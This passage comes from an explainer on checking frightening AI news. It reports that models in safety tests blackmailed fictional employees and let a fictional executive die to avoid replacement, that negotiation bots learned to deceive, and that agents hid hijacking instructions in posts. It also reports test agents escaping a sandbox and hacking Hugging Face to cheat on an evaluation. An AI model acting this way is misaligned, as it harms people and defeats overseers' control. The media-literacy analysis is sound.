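In June, Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several companies. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96 percent of the time. The rate was 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that models in real use typically have more alternatives.

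The system card described such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit", and a passage that Belshaw quotes in *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read* adds that they did not appear to reflect a tendency "present in ordinary contexts". This description and the 96 percent figure can both be right, because 96 percent is the rate within a situation that may almost never occur. If one office task in 100,000 put a model in that situation, it would blackmail someone in only about one task in 100,000 overall, but that would still be about 9,600 cases across a billion tasks. Nobody knows how often such situations arise, so readers can't judge the danger from either "rare" or "96 percent" alone.

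Most early news reports included the test's conditions, but not in the headline. Fortune's headline in May was *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025), which sounds as if a real engineer had an affair. The summary below it made clear that the scenario was fictional. The BBC's headline also left out the fictional company and the model's restricted choice, although the article explained both. Fox Business opened *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* by claiming that the model can blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use it", then described the fictional company in the next paragraph. People who saw only the headlines in a feed could easily conclude that an AI had blackmailed a real person.

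Researchers themselves sometimes leave out the test conditions. Aengus Lynch, who describes himself as a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X, "We see blackmail across all frontier models". Out of context, that sounds as if companies were finding blackmail in everyday use.

Later retellings were less faithful to the study. In October, four months after it came out, Burke (2025) called it a shock study in *Shocking report finds AI willing to let humans die to avoid shutdown*. Hypefresh's *Terrifying New Study Shows AI Might Choose to Kill Humans* set the test in "a dimly lit lab", where silence fell after a researcher asked Claude to accept deactivation, and quoted a shaken, unnamed engineer. Nolan's and the BBC's accounts describe a model reading emails at a fictional company and contain nothing like this scene.

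### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Anthropic's researchers also tried a more extreme scenario, in which an accident trapped an executive in a server room as the heat rose and the oxygen ran low. The AI could cancel the emergency alert that would save the executive's life. According to Nolan, most models took actions that led to the executive's death when they faced replacement and their goal conflicted with the executive's plans. The researchers called the setup "extremely contrived" and thought it even less likely to arise than the blackmail scenario.

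Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety for his YouTube channel, Species, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that his video about the blackmail test flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The new title was *It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown*. We can't tell from one video how many of the views came from the new title, but Spartz had good reason to prefer it.

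The video probably had an earlier title, because its source list is called *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*. That title was already false, because the AI's target was a fictional employee, not a researcher. The new title also presented a test as a real event, and replaced the blackmail scenario with one that Anthropic considered even less realistic.

The paper gives the new title some support. In the story, the models canceled an alert that would have saved a life. According to the transcript in Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025), their written reasoning showed that they understood the consequences. The title understates how many models did this, since it mentions only "an AI" when most of the tested models canceled the alert.

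A defender of the title could also argue that what the model believed matters, since in many legal systems someone who shoots into an empty bed, believing that a person is asleep in it, can be guilty of attempted murder. The video reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55 percent of the time when it believed the scenario was real and 6.5 percent when it believed it was in a test. This makes it harder to dismiss the model's behavior as playing along with an obvious game. But those figures are about blackmail, not the server room, and what a model writes about its situation is uncertain evidence of what it believes, if it believes anything.

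The word "literally" is still indefensible, because no employee was in danger and most people who read that an AI literally attempted murder will think someone was. "Most AI models let a fictional executive die in a safety test" would have been accurate and still alarming. The legal scholar Salib (2025) also used the word "murder" for these results, but the summary above his article began with "In recent simulations".

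The narration has a similar problem. Spartz claims that an AI "literally tried to murder a company employee" and only afterwards explains that researchers "set up a scenario". His source list cites a Newsweek article for the murder claim, but Anthropic's own documents for most details of the experiment. He also says the researchers "didn't even hint" at blackmail. It seems that nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, but the researchers strongly hinted at it by putting evidence of an affair beside news of a shutdown and leaving the models few other ways to avoid being shut down.

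### Predictions and unnamed experts

The same video turned a possibility into a prediction. Anthropic's researchers tested what AI agents with access to people's computers would do when they faced obstacles to their goals. Nolan reported that the models of mid-2025 were not in a position to act out these scenarios, but that future agents might be. In the video, this became "Soon, we'll have no idea if they're scheming or not." The Hugging Face hack a year later showed that worrying about future agents was reasonable, but it didn't show that a test in a fictional company justified the word "soon".

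Spartz also told viewers that "the godfathers of AI" had endorsed the results. The phrase usually refers to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Nothing in the video's source list supports this claim. The list's only entries for Hinton and Bengio are talks that it dates to 2024, before the experiment. Both men worry about AI trying to preserve itself and may well have found the results convincing, but their general warnings about that risk don't count as endorsements of a later study.

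Some titles don't make clear who holds an opinion. Free Systems found a popular TikTok clip titled, in capital letters, "Experts warn of danger if Anthropic's new model gets into the wrong hands!" Viewers can't tell how many experts gave the warning. A YouTube title, "Godfather of AI: We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes!", makes clear that the forecast comes from one person but presents it as a fact.

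### The drone that "killed" its operator

A story can also be wrong before any journalist hears it. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain. The society's summary, which Willison (2023) quoted on June 1, described "one simulated test" of a drone whose task was to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator gave the final yes or no. According to the summary, training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so it came to treat a "no" as an obstacle and attacked the operator.

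Social media posts presented this as something the Air Force had done. A widely shared tweet began "The Air Force trained an AI drone" and added that, after further training not to attack humans, the drone attacked communication towers so that nobody could tell it to stop. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, describes an Instagram video in which the drone "had a mind of its own".

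On June 2, the society added a notice to its website saying that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke". The test was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson told Full Fact that the service had conducted no such simulations (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*, 2023). Full Fact couldn't check every simulation the Air Force might have run, but the original source had withdrawn the claim, and Full Fact found no evidence that the incident had happened.

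The society's summary already described a simulated test, so people could spread the falsehood without exaggerating what it said. Someone who traced the tweet back to the summary on June 1 would have found apparent confirmation from a senior officer. Some experts in defense and AI were skeptical from the start, according to a BBC report that Full Fact cites, so a second opinion would have been more useful than the original document.

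### The Facebook chatbots

In 2017 newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they invented their own language. The original paper, *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), described how to teach chatbots to negotiate over books, hats and balls. The items were worth different numbers of points to each bot, and each bot tried to get as many points as possible. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then improved by practicing against another bot.

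This practice rewarded the bots for scoring points, not for using good English. When the researchers let both bots change as they practiced, the bots' messages drifted away from human language. Kahn (2026) explains in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* that one bot might produce "i i can i i i everything else" to mean that it would take three items and leave the rest. Lewis and colleagues dealt with this by holding one bot fixed and regularly retraining the other on the human negotiations.

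Facebook researchers working on chatbots changed their setup because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and they continued the research. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", and many reports suggested that Facebook had acted out of fear. The false version spread widely. The Hindu printed a news agency's story about the chatbots on August 1, and its readers' editor later used the case to warn that not all dystopian stories are based on facts.

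Reporters looking for something unsettling could have used another finding in the paper. The bots sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a "compromise". Lewis and colleagues wrote that the bots had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. This evidence of AI pursuing a goal dishonestly was more relevant to AI safety than the garbled English.

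A similar story spread in early 2026, when AI agents on the social network Moltbook appeared to ask for private channels where humans couldn't read their messages. A researcher who looked into the three most viral screenshots found that two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that didn't exist. Dhruv Batra, who worked on the 2017 experiment, told Kahn that the agents had probably absorbed the old news coverage from their training data. If so, the exaggerated story about that experiment may have helped produce the behavior that alarmed people in 2026.

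### Errors that make AI look safer

Reassuring claims can be false in the same ways. "No serious researcher believes AI could cause extinction" is false, since Hinton and Bengio both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In AI Impacts' survey that year, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5 percent, so "Most researchers expect extinction" is false too.

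Calling AI risk a "hoax" goes further than calling it small. A hoax is a deliberate deception, so the word accuses people who warn about AI of not believing their own warnings. That may be true of a few, but it is hard to believe of Nate Soares and David Krueger, who stopped saving for retirement because of their fears about AI.

Vague appeals to experts can reassure people as well as alarm them. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that most AI experts in academia and industry say there is "no scientific support" for claims of imminent danger to all of humanity, but it cited no survey. If "imminent" means by 2030, most experts probably think the danger is very low, since the median estimate on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was 0.3 percent for a far smaller catastrophe. But a reader who missed the word "imminent" might conclude that most experts see no danger.

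Leaving out a date can also make a title more reassuring than the article's claim. Gary Marcus claimed that people need not worry about extinction by 2030, but his article is titled *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Someone who sees only the title is told that AI will never cause human extinction.

People can also draw false conclusions after learning that a frightening story was exaggerated. Moltbook's agents weren't plotting, but the site still had security problems. Kahn reports that a security firm found an unsecured database there exposing 35,000 email addresses, private messages and 1.5 million API keys, which software uses to access online services. Another analysis found that 2.6 percent of posts contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the agents that read them. Similarly, the blackmail study was a test, but that is no reason to dismiss it, because tests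 are meant to find dangerous behavior before it hurts anyone.

### Does emotion make people believe false headlines?

Misinformation is often emotional. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a review in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotional arguments and rhetoric in health misinformation than in factual information. But this finding doesn't show that emotion makes people believe misinformation.

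For *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* (2020), Martel, Pennycook and Rand asked 409 Americans how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions, then had them judge true and false political headlines. People who reported stronger emotions, whether pleasant or unpleasant, found the false headlines more believable. Their feelings made little difference to how they judged the true ones.

Martel and colleagues ran four more experiments with 3,884 people to test whether emotion was the cause. They told some participants to rely on emotion and others to rely on reason, and three of the experiments also had a group with neither instruction. Participants rated headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true"). False headlines averaged about 2.3 in the emotion group and 2.2 in the group with no instruction.

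The researchers describe this as roughly a 10 percent increase in belief, measured from the bottom of the scale. A careless headline writer could turn that into "Emotion makes people 10 percent more likely to fall for fake news", which would be wrong, since even the emotion group thought the headlines were probably false. The fourth experiment used a different pool of participants and found no effect, perhaps because those participants followed the instructions less closely. Telling people to use reason didn't help them more than telling them nothing.

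Later evidence is weaker still. In *Emotions in misinformation studies*, Lühring, Shetty and colleagues (2024) repeated the first study with 422 people in an Austrian project, using headlines about COVID-19. They found only two significant links between emotions and poorer judgment in the expected direction for false headlines, whereas Martel and colleagues had found 35 links. One of the two was for people who had felt afraid, but with so many emotions tested, a couple of links could easily appear by chance. It might also matter that the Austrian project asked about feelings over the past few days rather than at that moment, and that most of its participants leaned left.

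Neither study tested headlines about AI, and neither showed some people a frightening version of a story and others a calm one. Someone frightened by an AI story may check it less carefully, but these experiments give only modest support for that idea. Many people who believed the drone story may simply have trusted an Air Force colonel.

### What corrections can do

Corrections help, but often only partly. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which false information continued to influence people's reasoning after a retraction. The effect of a correction also varies with its wording and audience.

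Many people who believe a false story never see the correction. Suppose one such story convinces 500,000 people, a correction reaches one in five of them, and 70 percent of those change their minds. The correction then persuades 70,000 people, and 430,000 still believe the story, even though it worked on most of those who saw it.

Old versions of a story also stay in circulation after a correction. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* has a corrected headline, but its web address still contains the original claim that the drone killed its simulated operator. The chatbot story lasted much longer. By August 3, 2017, Sneha had reported in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI* that the researchers had reprogrammed the bots rather than shut them down. In 2021, Misbar corrected the story again in *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* because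 some social media posts presented it as recent news.

A correction can mislead people if it leaves out what is still true. When Hamilton corrected the drone story, he said the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to realize that this was "a plausible outcome". Someone who hears only that the story was false may assume that experts have ruled out such behavior. A better correction would be: "The Air Force says it never ran this test. The colonel who described it still thinks an AI drone could behave this way."

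## When consulting many sources improves accuracy, and when it misleads

Consulting many sources is much better than consulting one only if the sources can be wrong in different ways. In June 2023, someone who checked several sources about the Air Force drone story was more likely to find a skeptic than someone who read only one, but many of those sources would have repeated the same summary of a colonel's talk.

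### Why averaging helps

Averaging estimates helps most when some sources are too high and others too low, because their errors partly cancel. Suppose two people estimate what share of a town's workers use AI every week, and the true figure is 50 percent. If one says 40 and the other says 70, they miss by 10 and 20 points, but their average of 55 misses by only 5. If they say 60 and 70 instead, their individual errors are the same size, but their average misses by 15, midway between the two errors.

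A formula gives the improvement in accuracy from consulting many sources. Suppose there are *n* sources, each with a typical error of *s* points (strictly, *s* is the standard deviation of a source's errors, and *s*² is the variance). The correlation *r* measures how closely the sources' errors match. It is 0 if one source's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if they all make the same error.

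To find the variance of the average, add the *n* variances, each equal to *s*², to the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances between different sources, each equal to *rs*². Then divide the total by *n*². The result simplifies to

variance of the average = *s*² × [*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*].

The second term in the brackets shrinks as the number of sources grows, but the first term stays the same. With ten sources, each with a typical error of 20 points, the variance of the average is 400 × 0.1 = 40 if the errors are unrelated. The typical error of the average is the square root of 40, or about 6 points. If the correlation is 0.6, the variance is 400 × (0.6 + 0.04) = 256, and the typical error is still 16 points.

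| Number of sources | Typical error, r = 0 | Typical error, r = 0.6 | Typical error, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 17.9 | 20 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 16 | 20 |
| 100 | 2 | 15.5 | 20 |

Two independent sources are more accurate here than a hundred whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. Someone who has read ten similar articles would therefore gain much more from one based on different evidence than from ninety more like them.

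### Ten outlets and one post

When ten outlets copy a claim from one post, *r* is 1 for that claim, and reading all ten is no better than reading the post. The same outlets can still be independent on another point. Much of the coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation repeated his thread, but Axios asked him how long he had worked at Anthropic. That made its article a separate check on his career, though it still relied on his word. Because one article can mix original reporting with copied material, readers need to ask where each claim came from.

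Repetition can make a claim more believable, even to people inclined to doubt it. Australian National University's *‘Fuel to the fire’* describes research in which participants, over 90 percent of whom endorsed climate science, found climate-skeptical claims more believable after seeing them a second time, even when they could later identify which side the claims supported. The tenth article about a post may therefore make the post's claim feel truer without adding any evidence.

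### Errors that averaging can't remove

The formula covers only errors that vary from source to source, not a bias that all the sources share. Suppose every source tends to be 15 points too high, in addition to its own random error of 20 points. The typical error of the average is √(15² + 20²/10), or about 16 points, with ten otherwise independent sources, and still about 15 points with a million.

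Estimates of AI risk could easily share a bias. If worried researchers are more likely to post their estimates, the average posted estimate will be higher than the average among all researchers, however many posts a reader finds. If companies discourage their employees from discussing danger, the average of the employees' public estimates will be too low. Broad sourcing therefore requires sources with different interests, as well as many of them. But opposite biases don't necessarily cancel. Averaging a campaigner's 90 percent with a salesman's 0 percent gives 45 percent, and there is no reason to expect that to be right.

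Nobody can measure *s* or *r* for forecasts of extinction, because there are no past outcomes to compare the forecasts with. The formula can show why a hundred estimates that rest on one argument deserve less trust than a hundred independent ones, but readers can't use it to work out how close the average is to the truth.

### Leaving the page

Averaging works for numbers, but not for a claim such as "an AI blackmailed its engineer", which is either true or false. To judge such a claim, readers need to know which sources deserve trust. One way to find out is lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about its author and claim.

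In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) observed ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they evaluated live websites. The historians and students often fell for easily faked features, such as an official appearance. The fact-checkers opened new tabs to look up who was behind the site.

*It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) gives the example of the International Life Sciences Institute, whose website describes it as a nonprofit that provides science to improve health. A few seconds of searching shows that giant food corporations back it and that it has long fought regulation. Someone could read the website carefully for an hour without discovering this.

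In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested whether high school students could learn lateral reading. In one urban school district, 271 students had six lessons on it during a required government course, while 228 others took the usual course. The students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging whether online content was credible. According to Andrews, their scores doubled but still reached only half the possible points, so they must have started at about a quarter. The researchers had helped develop the curriculum they were testing.

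Later research suggests that lateral reading often helps, but not reliably. In *Judging a text by its author*, Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) combined 64 studies of lessons on judging sources, with 17,120 participants. Lateral reading had the largest average effect of the four approaches they compared, at 0.55 standard deviations, so about 71 percent of trained people would score above the average untrained person, compared with 50 percent if the training did nothing. But the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect to a very large positive one.

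Across all four approaches, the lessons changed how people searched (by 0.51 standard deviations) more than they improved their judgments of credibility (by 0.29). Some people apparently learn to search differently without getting much better at deciding what to believe.

Short lessons have had weaker results. In *The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students*, Martini, Floris and colleagues ran an experiment in which 2,288 Italian students judged Instagram posts containing real or fake science. A 20-minute video on lateral reading did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, although it helped the few who used the method. Another video, which taught students to recognize manipulative tactics, made them more skeptical of all the posts, including scientifically sound ones. Someone who learns only that AI stories are often exaggerated could likewise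 start to doubt accurate ones.

*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) tested a nationally representative German sample of 2,666 adults. Some learned lateral reading and others learned to search for evidence about specific claims. Both groups improved slightly at telling trustworthy from untrustworthy information, but some of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, the control group had also improved and no longer clearly differed from the trained groups.

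More practice may help. After 3,488 students at Georgia State University completed 150 minutes of online lessons over a semester, their scores rose by 18 percent, according to The Conversation's *College students are bombarded by misinformation*. This figure compares scores at the start and end of the course, so some of the rise may have come from taking a similar test twice or from the rest of the course.

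### When searching makes people more wrong

Lateral reading involves searching the internet, but searching alone can make people more likely to believe misinformation. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, most of them only a few days old. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles.

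In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged some of the 3,006 participants to search online before answering. This raised the share who rated a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 percentage points, from roughly 30 percent to 36 percent. In the second, participants judged an article before and after searching. Among those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6 percent switched to "true", while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false". The effect was about as large for the same articles three to six months later, after fact-checkers had had time to respond.

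In the fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded participants' Google results through a browser extension. Participants were more likely than the control group to believe false articles when at least a tenth of the links in their results came from unreliable news sites, but not when they saw only very reliable sites. The bad results may not have caused the false beliefs, because the people who got them may have differed in other ways. But the search terms offer a plausible explanation. When participants pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77 percent of searches returned at least one unreliable site among the top ten results, compared with 21 percent of searches using other terms.

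One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Among searches that included "engineered" before "famine", 63 percent returned an unreliable site, compared with none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered". Reliable outlets had little reason to use the phrase, so it led people to outlets that repeated the story. Aslett and colleagues note that low-quality outlets often reuse one another's stories, so what looks like independent confirmation can come mostly from the same place.

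The same thing could happen with claims about AI. Searching for "AI literally attempted murder" will probably find people repeating that claim, while searching for the name of the company and the test is more likely to find the original study. Nobody in these experiments searched for claims about AI risk, though, and search engines have changed since then.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles. In the first experiment, belief rose by 7.2 points for true articles and 5.7 points for false ones. Much of the effect may therefore have been a general increase in belief, because people usually found something that seemed to support whatever they looked up.

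*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite effect. In the study, 104 people watched misleading videos about the pandemic and then searched online for information about them. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They doubted the videos before they searched, which may have affected what they looked for and how they read the results.

### Asking an AI chatbot

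Many people now ask a chatbot instead of checking several sources themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) had people judge whether news items were real and then discuss them with an AI. One participant was 60 out of 100 confident that a genuine report about voting in Kyrgyzstan was fake. After the AI explained the country's politics and elections, the participant was completely confident that it was real. The conversations reduced belief in misinformation, but people gained no lasting ability to spot it themselves.

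*Just the Facts* (2026) reports that conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received personalized chatbot replies moved an average of 0.35 points toward the correct answer, compared with 0.1 points in the control group. They were also more likely to feel better informed.

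A chatbot can also mislead people if it is told to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) cites experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which a March 2025 version of GPT-4o tried to persuade people. When it was told to use plenty of information, 62 percent of its factual claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Newer models may be more accurate, and most people who ask a chatbot to check a story aren't asking it to persuade them, but a reply full of factual claims can still be unreliable.

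A chatbot that summarizes ten articles can save its user time, but it can't make those articles independent of one another. Asking several chatbots helps less than it seems to, because they were trained on much of the same text and may search the same websites. The companies that make them also have a financial interest in how the public views AI. A chatbot is most useful for checking a claim when it points to the original study, which the user can then read.

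### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

In 2020 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested what happens when loyal viewers of one partisan news channel watch its rival for weeks. They published the final study as *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025).

Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, describes a study of 763 people, mostly strong conservatives who watched about 14 hours of prime-time Fox News a week. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 40 percent or so $15 an hour to watch CNN instead for four weeks, and they watched an average of 5.8 hours a week. Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, reports that these viewers had to pass quizzes on the programs to get paid and answered an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly.

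The CNN viewers became less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent mail-in ballots, and more likely to agree that Fox would not cover a mistake by Donald Trump. Their rating of Trump fell by about three points on a "feeling thermometer", but the researchers found no effect on how they voted. Their trust in CNN didn't rise, so they learned from a source they still disliked.

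Broockman and Kalla attribute much of the change to what each channel left out. Fox said little about Trump's failures during the pandemic, while CNN said little about successes such as the agreements between Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A viewer can believe only true statements and still have a distorted picture if one channel chooses all of them. Someone who reads only campaigners against superintelligence, or only their critics, may have the same problem.

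The experiment is an imperfect test of using many sources, because participants replaced some of their Fox viewing with CNN and learned less of what Fox was covering. It also required many hours of viewing and a cash payment. Two months later, most participants had gone back to Fox, and their opinions had almost completely reverted.

Hearing the other side doesn't always moderate people's views. When Greg Kestin put counterarguments to Nate Soares at Harvard, the audience's average estimate of the risk from AI still rose.

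### When equal time misleads

The main objection to hearing many views is that it can create false balance. If 97 scientists agree and three don't, a program that interviews one from each side gives viewers a poor idea of what scientists think.

Giving sources equal weight can also make an answer less accurate. Suppose one source has a typical error of 10 points and another, independent source has a typical error of 20. The simple average of the two is typically off by about 11 points, so the reader would do better to ignore the weaker source. If she gives the better source four times as much weight, the error falls to about 9, so the weaker source is still useful, but only if she can tell that it is weaker.

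Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether people make this correction themselves. In one experiment, 393 Americans saw how a panel of economists had responded to a statement. The panel largely agreed on some issues. For example, 93 percent thought a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules, and only 2 percent disagreed. The panel was divided on others. On whether a higher federal minimum wage would clearly hurt the job prospects of low-skilled workers, 38 percent agreed and 36 percent disagreed.

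All participants saw the exact percentages. Some also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the economists on the issues where the panel was nearly unanimous. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement on these issues to guide government policy. On the divided issues, the comments made little difference.

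The participants had enough information to see that the dissenting economist was unusual, but the comment still influenced them. Koehler suggests that people may fail to discount a comment that was selected because it was unusual, or that they may think of any issue with two sides as roughly evenly split. People could likewise fail to discount a frightening estimate even when they know it went viral because it was extreme.

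Journalists can try to prevent this with weight-of-evidence reporting, in which they describe the opposing views but also say where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. In three experiments on climate change (*When fairness is flawed*, 2022), Imundo and Rapp found that reading a contrarian's argument made people think experts agreed less, even when the article also presented the consensus view, and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. People who then read a statement about the weight of the evidence showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the consensus. Rapp told Northwestern University (2022) that people use the consensus view if someone reminds them of it.

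These results seem more hopeful than Koehler's, but the two studies differed in what they compared. Koehler compared people who saw percentages and comments with people who saw only percentages, and found that the comments did some damage. Imundo and Rapp found that a clear statement after the comments could make up for such damage. An article that quotes both sides should therefore probably explain the balance of opinion plainly after the quotations.

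### Weighing experts who are widely split

Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe run from a fraction of a percent to 70 percent, so there is no consensus like the 97 percent agreement among climate scientists on human-caused warming. Whether giving opposing views equal time is misleading therefore depends on the exact claim.

A debate over whether AI will cause human extinction by 2030 is close to false balance, because most experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought even a much smaller catastrophe very unlikely by then. A debate over whether the risk this century is large enough to justify strict regulation doesn't have this problem, because well-informed people disagree and the answer depends partly on values. A journalist who left out extinction would also misreport expert opinion, since many AI researchers give it a probability well above zero.

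Equal time can also mislead viewers when opinions are spread along a scale. Ruth Hallam and her nine colleagues gave estimates from 0.1 to 60 percent, with a median of 5. If a program interviews the two with the lowest and highest estimates, viewers who average the two figures will settle on about 30 percent, which is six times the median and about three times the mean.

Interviewing two typical researchers would cause the opposite problem. In one of Koehler's experiments with film reviews, people who saw two moderate reviews perceived more agreement among the critics than people who saw only the totals. If Hallam and another researcher who says 5 percent appear together, viewers may never learn that one colleague says 60 percent and another says 0.1 percent.

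A weight-of-evidence statement about AI has to describe the spread of expert estimates as well as the middle. It could read, "In a 2023 survey, the typical AI researcher put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5 percent, but about four in ten put it at 10 percent or more. Skilled forecasters from outside the field have put the chance of extinction much lower." Readers don't get a single number from this, but they can see that neither 0 nor 70 percent is typical.

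Counting experts is only a rough guide to how much weight each view deserves. Suppose nine researchers belong to the same small community, read the same books and make errors that have a correlation of 0.6, while a tenth works independently. If each person alone has a typical error of 20 points, the average of the nine has a typical error of about 16. The most accurate weighting would give the outsider about 39 percent of the total weight, while a simple count would give her 10 percent.

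This reasoning could apply to people who fear extinction and have learned from one another, or to skeptics who all rely on the same few arguments. It is easy to abuse, because any crank can claim to be an independent thinker. The calculation assumes that the outsider is as accurate as each of the others, and nobody can verify that for forecasts of extinction. Readers can at least ask whether the outsider knows the subject and has evidence the others lack.

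Koehler suggested testing whether people form a more accurate impression of expert opinion when they see several comments, in proportion to how many experts hold each view. A program could do this with Hallam's group by interviewing all ten researchers. Viewers would hear four who put the risk at 2 percent or less, three who say 5, two who say 10 or 15, and one who says 60.

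## Checking a frightening AI report step by step

Someone who sees a frightening AI story in a feed usually wants to know fairly soon how worried to be. Checking it takes seven steps, most of which involve leaving the page, as the fact-checkers did in the research on lateral reading:

1. State the claim exactly.
2. Find the first document.
3. Separate what happened from what people say it foreshadows.
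4. Look for the affected party's account.
5. Look for an independent assessment.
6. Read the best skeptic and the best worried expert.
7. Note what remains unknown.

In July 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The story is good to practice on because important facts were still coming out five weeks later.

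### State the claim exactly

Many people first saw the story as a headline on July 21. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the models had hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Other headlines called the agent "rogue", a word that suggests rebellion or malice, as Stokel-Walker (2026) noted in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*.

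A more exact version would be: "AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's computers, and nobody had told them to." This sentence makes three claims, about the escape, the break-in and the lack of human direction, and any of them could be false while the others are true. "Rogue" is harder to check because it suggests a motive. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, warns that even words like "wanting" can lead readers to assume that AI is sentient. The more exact version leaves out such words without understating how serious the break-in is.

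### Find the first document

The headlines came from a statement that OpenAI (2026) published on July 21, which supported all three claims. It also explained that the agents were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had prompted them to find and exploit security flaws, though not Hugging Face's, and had deliberately reduced their safeguards to measure the most they could do. With these details, the incident looked more like a hacking test that had reached real systems than a chatbot turning on its users.

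A company knows the most about what happened on its own computers, but it also chooses how to describe it. The title of OpenAI's announcement presented the incident as a partnership with Hugging Face. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the announcement a masterclass in marketing that underplayed what OpenAI had done, according to The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026). In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun made nearly the opposite complaint, that OpenAI was using the danger to advertise its technology. Both objected to how OpenAI framed the break-in, but neither denied that it had happened.

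OpenAI called its findings preliminary and added to the statement on July 28 and 29. In one addition, it disclosed that the models had also used accounts on four other services. Anyone who read the page only on July 21 would have missed this, so it helps to note the date of the version one reads.

Readers who find technical documents difficult can look for a writer who starts from those documents. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) introduced the three documents then available before explaining the story.

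### Separate what happened from what it may foreshadow

In TIME's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) wrote that the breach was serious but that its immediate consequences were limited, then added that similar behavior inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Both statements are reasonable, but only the first describes something that happened.

A reader can separate what happened from what might happen by listing them in two columns. The escape, the break-in and the stolen data go on the left, and none of them threatened humanity's survival. Attacks on power grids and a permanent loss of human control go on the right. OpenAI's later description of the incident as a "warning shot" also goes on the right, because it concerns what might come next.

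What is in the left column can still be a good reason to worry about what is in the right column. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, wrote that the system had not set its own high-level goals and was only trying to cheat on a test. He also thought the hack should be a wake-up call, because nobody could guarantee that future models wouldn't do similar things.

### Look for the affected party's account

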